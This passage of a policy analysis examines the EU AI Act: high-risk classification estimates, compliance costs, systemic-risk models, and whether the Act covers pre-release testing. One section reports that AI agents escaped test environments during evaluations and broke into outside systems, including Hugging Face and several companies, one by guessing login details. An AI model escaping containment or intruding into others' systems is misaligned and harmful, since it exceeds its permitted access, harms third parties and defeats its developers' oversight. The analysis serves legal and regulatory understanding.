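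This study dates from March 2023, three months before Parliament adopted its position. The researchers later added more systems, and appliedAI Institute for Europe's *Risk Classification Database* (2024) holds 641 systems. The institute acknowledges that the 2023 analysis did not account for the exemption in Article 6(3).

A newer and larger study, appliedAI Institute for Europe's *Risky Business or Safe Bets*, applies the final Act to 628 German AI start-ups. The researchers collected 2,451 uses of AI from the companies' websites and product materials. A language model classified each use, and legal experts reviewed the results. Each start-up got the label of its riskiest use, except for 69 that the researchers could not classify. Of the other 559, 25.4% were high-risk, 26.3% had only transparency duties, 48.3% were low-risk, and none had a prohibited product.

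| Estimate | What it counts | Version of the law | High-risk | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commission, 2021 | AI applications | 2021 proposal | 5–15% | No figure |
| appliedAI, 2023 | 106 company systems | Drafts of early 2023 | 18% | 40% |
| appliedAI Institute, 2026 | 628 start-ups, by riskiest use | Final Act before the Omnibus, without the Article 6(3) exemption | 23% | 11% |

The institute concludes that the Commission's estimate does not apply to German start-ups. But the institute counted start-ups with at least one high-risk use, whereas the Commission estimated the share of applications that are high-risk. The 559 start-ups had about 3.9 uses each, or roughly 2,200 in total. If each of the 142 high-risk start-ups had just one high-risk use, about 6% of all uses would be high-risk, which is near the bottom of the Commission's range. If all their uses were high-risk, the share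 would be about 25%. The study is good evidence that many start-ups will have to deal with the high-risk rules, but much weaker evidence that the Commission underestimated the share of high-risk applications.

Classifying products from their websites also has some basis in the Act, which defines a system's intended purpose partly by its promotional material. Leaving out the exemption for narrow or preparatory tasks is a bigger problem. It overstates the high-risk share, since some of these tools may qualify for the exemption.

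The researchers did not expect the Omnibus to change their results much, because they thought it altered only the dates. It also narrowed the definition of a safety component, but this probably removed few products from the high-risk category. The Commission still says that most AI systems pose limited or no risk. That is consistent with all of these figures except the top of the 2023 range.

### The cost of being high-risk

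Studies for the 2021 impact assessment estimated that, under the original proposal, a company with 50 employees would spend €216,000 to €319,000 on compliance for one product in its first year. A 12-person firm that sells a CV-ranking tool might pay less, but hardly in proportion to its size, since it needs a risk management system and technical documentation however few people it employs.

In each risk group used by the appliedAI Institute for Europe, the median start-up had raised a total of between €1.4 million and €2.4 million, so the first year of compliance would use up roughly 9% to 22% of its funding. High-risk start-ups had still raised more on average than low-risk ones. The institute takes this as a sign that investors have not yet allowed for the cost, but the funding data date from July 2024, before the Act was in force, when investors had little reason to do so.

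Nobody can estimate the cost precisely while the technical standards are missing. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one harmonised standard, on quality management, according to the Parliament research service's briefing *AI Act – Implementation timeline* (Marcelin, 2026).

### How companies can respond to an unclear boundary

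A company that does not know whether its product is high-risk can comply with the high-risk rules anyway, change the product, describe it differently, or decide that it is not high-risk and see whether an authority objects.

Sometimes the law is meant to make companies change their products. The institute gives the example of shift-planning software, which may be low-risk if it relies on the expected number of customers but could easily become high-risk if it uses employees' characteristics. A company that removes those characteristics from its software avoids the high-risk duties, and employees are no longer assessed on them.

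Providers cannot avoid the high-risk category just by changing a product's description. The researchers could not classify a platform for improving the "safety, performance, and longevity" of lithium-ion batteries. Its maker could delete "safety" from its website without changing the software. But this would not help if a malfunction could start a fire in a regulated product, because classification also depends on whether failure would be dangerous, regardless of marketing. The Commission's draft guidelines also require providers to describe the intended purpose consistently in all their materials, as Gowling WLG's *EU AI Act Commission publishes draft guidelines* points out.

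Small companies have a financial reason to take the last option. A start-up with a turnover of €2 million can be fined at most 3% of that, or €60,000, for breaching the high-risk rules, far less than the estimated cost of complying. The maximum fine reaches €216,000 only at a turnover of €7.2 million. But an authority can also order the company to comply or stop selling the product, and large customers may refuse to buy a tool without the paperwork.

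There is little evidence yet of how companies behave. The institute advises start-ups to classify their products early to avoid "costly surprises" and later redesigns, but it did not track whether they changed anything. The EU database should eventually show how many providers claim the exemption. Providers do not need the exemption until the duties start in December 2027, so the number of early entries would be a poor guide to the final number.

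### Models above the compute threshold

General-purpose models should be easier to count, because the Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations. According to Corporate Europe Observatory, only GPT-4 exceeded this threshold in March 2024, but developers have since trained much larger models.

The Commission sent its first formal requests for information to more than 30 providers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, according to Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), a Chinese legal commentary, which adds that the Commission did not publish the full list of recipients. This gives a rough idea of how many companies the model rules reach, but not of how many models are above 10^25, because one provider can have several and some recipients may have none. The Act requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk,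 which would give an official count.

Any such count also depends on whether it includes models that a company has trained but not released.

### The agents that left their test environments

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment during an internal cybersecurity evaluation and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic reported that a Claude model had gained access to three outside organisations during testing. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports that Google disclosed in September that a Gemini model had entered three companies' systems by finding information online and guessing login details.

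According to OpenAI's technical report, an "internal-only research model" had the broadest confirmed role in the Hugging Face break-in. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) points out this detail, which matters for the law.

The Commission has been able to enforce the rules on general-purpose AI models since 2 August 2026. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported on 14 October that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. According to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026), both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the Commission's AI Office found the documents insufficient. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said that the office's requests to providers covered security, external evaluation and monitoring of how people use the models.

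On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic that could open that month or in January. But *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes a spokesperson who said the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies.

### The case that the Act does not cover the tests

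The wording of the articles favours the companies. Article 2(1) applies the model rules to providers "placing on the market" general-purpose models. Article 3(63) excludes models from its definition while developers use them for research, development or prototyping before placing them on the market. Article 2(8) also excludes research, testing and development before a model or system is "placed on the market or put into service". A security evaluation of an unreleased model seems to be this kind of activity.

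The Act generally does not apply to a model used only internally, according to *Are you a GPAI model provider*, a guide by the law firm Weil. Gianmarco Gori, a researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that the Act is product legislation built around concepts such as placing on the market, so using its powers on unreleased models "raises complex interpretive questions".

Article 2(8) does not exempt testing in real-world conditions from the Act, which defines such testing as a temporary trial of a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory. OpenAI's agents reached the real world, but the company meant to keep them in a simulated environment, so their escape does not fit that definition well.

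### The case that it does

The Commission told Soares that providers of advanced models must assess and reduce each model's systemic risks "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement". The reasoning is that a company cannot make a model safe if it only starts assessing risks on the day of release. The code of practice, which OpenAI and Anthropic have signed, also requires risk assessment during development. According to people familiar with the Commission's plans, the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research.

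This argument works best for a model that the company later sells, because the Act clearly applies to it at some point. Pistillo (2025), in *Internal deployment in the AI Act*, distinguishes that situation from a model that never leaves the company, and sets out how the law might apply there too:

1. A company that builds its own model into an AI system and starts using that system itself in the EU puts the system into service.
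2. Under recital 97, a model built into such a system counts as placed on the market.
3. The exclusion for testing before release then no longer applies.

If OpenAI gave staff in a European office a coding assistant based on an unreleased model, the Act could therefore cover the model even if no customer had used it. The Act would be harder to apply to a model used only by American staff in America.

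Recital 97 also contains the best reply to this argument. It says the duties do not apply to a company's own model if the company uses it for "purely internal processes" that are not essential for providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. The Commission's 2025 guidelines still list some internal use as an example of placing a model on the market, as Freshfields notes. A coding assistant that helps build the next commercial model might be essential for a product, and an intrusion that exposed people's private data could affect their rights. But recitals can help interpret an article and cannot override it, so the Commission would be relying on the weaker part of the text.

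OpenAI might also invoke Article 2(6), which excludes models developed and put into service for the "sole purpose of scientific research and development". Pistillo reads this narrowly, because recital 25 distinguishes scientific research from research aimed at products. The Act defines neither, so he borrows from the EU's chemicals law, which defines scientific research as work done under controlled conditions with less than a tonne of a substance a year. By analogy, training a small model to study how neural networks work would qualify, but improving a commercial model would not. The agents also escaped from the test, so it was hardly done under controlled conditions.

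Pistillo admits that the analogy is imperfect. Some purely scientific projects, such as the Large Hadron Collider, are enormous, and EU data protection law counts technological development as scientific research.

The answer therefore depends on which model was in the test:

| Model in the test | Does the Act cover the test? |
|---|---|
| Already on sale in the EU | Probably, because the exclusion for testing ends at release |
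| Unreleased, but later on sale | Yes according to the Commission, but disputed |
| Unreleased, but used by the company's staff in the EU | Possibly, through recital 97 |
| Never used outside experiments | Probably not |

The Commission's case is strongest for models that were already on sale or that the companies later released, and weakest for an internal research model like the one that played the largest part in the Hugging Face break-in.

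The same uncertainty affects the duty to report serious incidents. Bastians and Herbosch (2026) argue in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face break-in but that future incidents may not be reportable. The Commission has already taken a fairly broad view of the duty. According to Soares, it acknowledged that OpenAI had failed to file a required report on a May incident in which models escaped from testing and interacted with RubyGems, a service that distributes software packages.

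Lawmakers have a good reason not to regulate research. Regulators want companies to look for dangerous abilities before release, and a company may test or disclose less if a failed test can lead to a fine. But whether the model was for sale made no difference to the break-in Hugging Face suffered. A law could require secure test environments and incident reports without regulating what researchers study. California's SB 53 partly does this by requiring large developers to assess and manage catastrophic risks from their internal use of frontier models.

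Even if the Commission wins the argument, its strongest power, to restrict or recall a model on the EU market, is of limited use against a model that hasn't been released. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, told Soares that providers can also say they have fixed the problem or switched to another model. He suggested that regulators could restrict a model's internet access until its provider has dealt with the safety problems.

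### Where the exclusion came from

The 2021 proposal had no general exclusion for research. It may not have needed one, because most of its duties began when a provider sold a system or put it into service. The Council's 2022 position excluded all research and development activity on AI systems, as well as systems developed solely for scientific research. The latter exclusion became Article 2(6). Parliament's 2023 position excluded research, testing and development before a system went on the market, which is the basis of Article 2(8). The exclusion in the definition of a general-purpose model came later, because the negotiators didn't write that definition until the trilogue.

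The closest documented company request to the research exclusion came from Google, which asked in June 2022 for an exemption for research models. The Council and Parliament had not yet adopted their positions, but Google's request concerned duties on general-purpose AI, while both institutions excluded research on AI systems of every kind. Hub France IA wanted something similar. Lawmakers had a simpler reason to exclude research, since product safety law normally starts to apply when a product reaches the market. Google may have supported the exclusion, but there is no good evidence that Google caused it.

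The final Act words the exclusion for testing differently from Parliament's position, which could matter in the OpenAI and Anthropic cases. Parliament excluded testing only "provided that" developers respected fundamental rights and EU law. A company whose agents had broken into someone else's computers would have struggled to meet that condition. The final Article 2(8) still requires research and testing to comply with EU law, but in a separate sentence, so a company that breaks the law during a test does not clearly lose the exclusion. The new wording favours developers, but that alone does not show that any of them asked for it.
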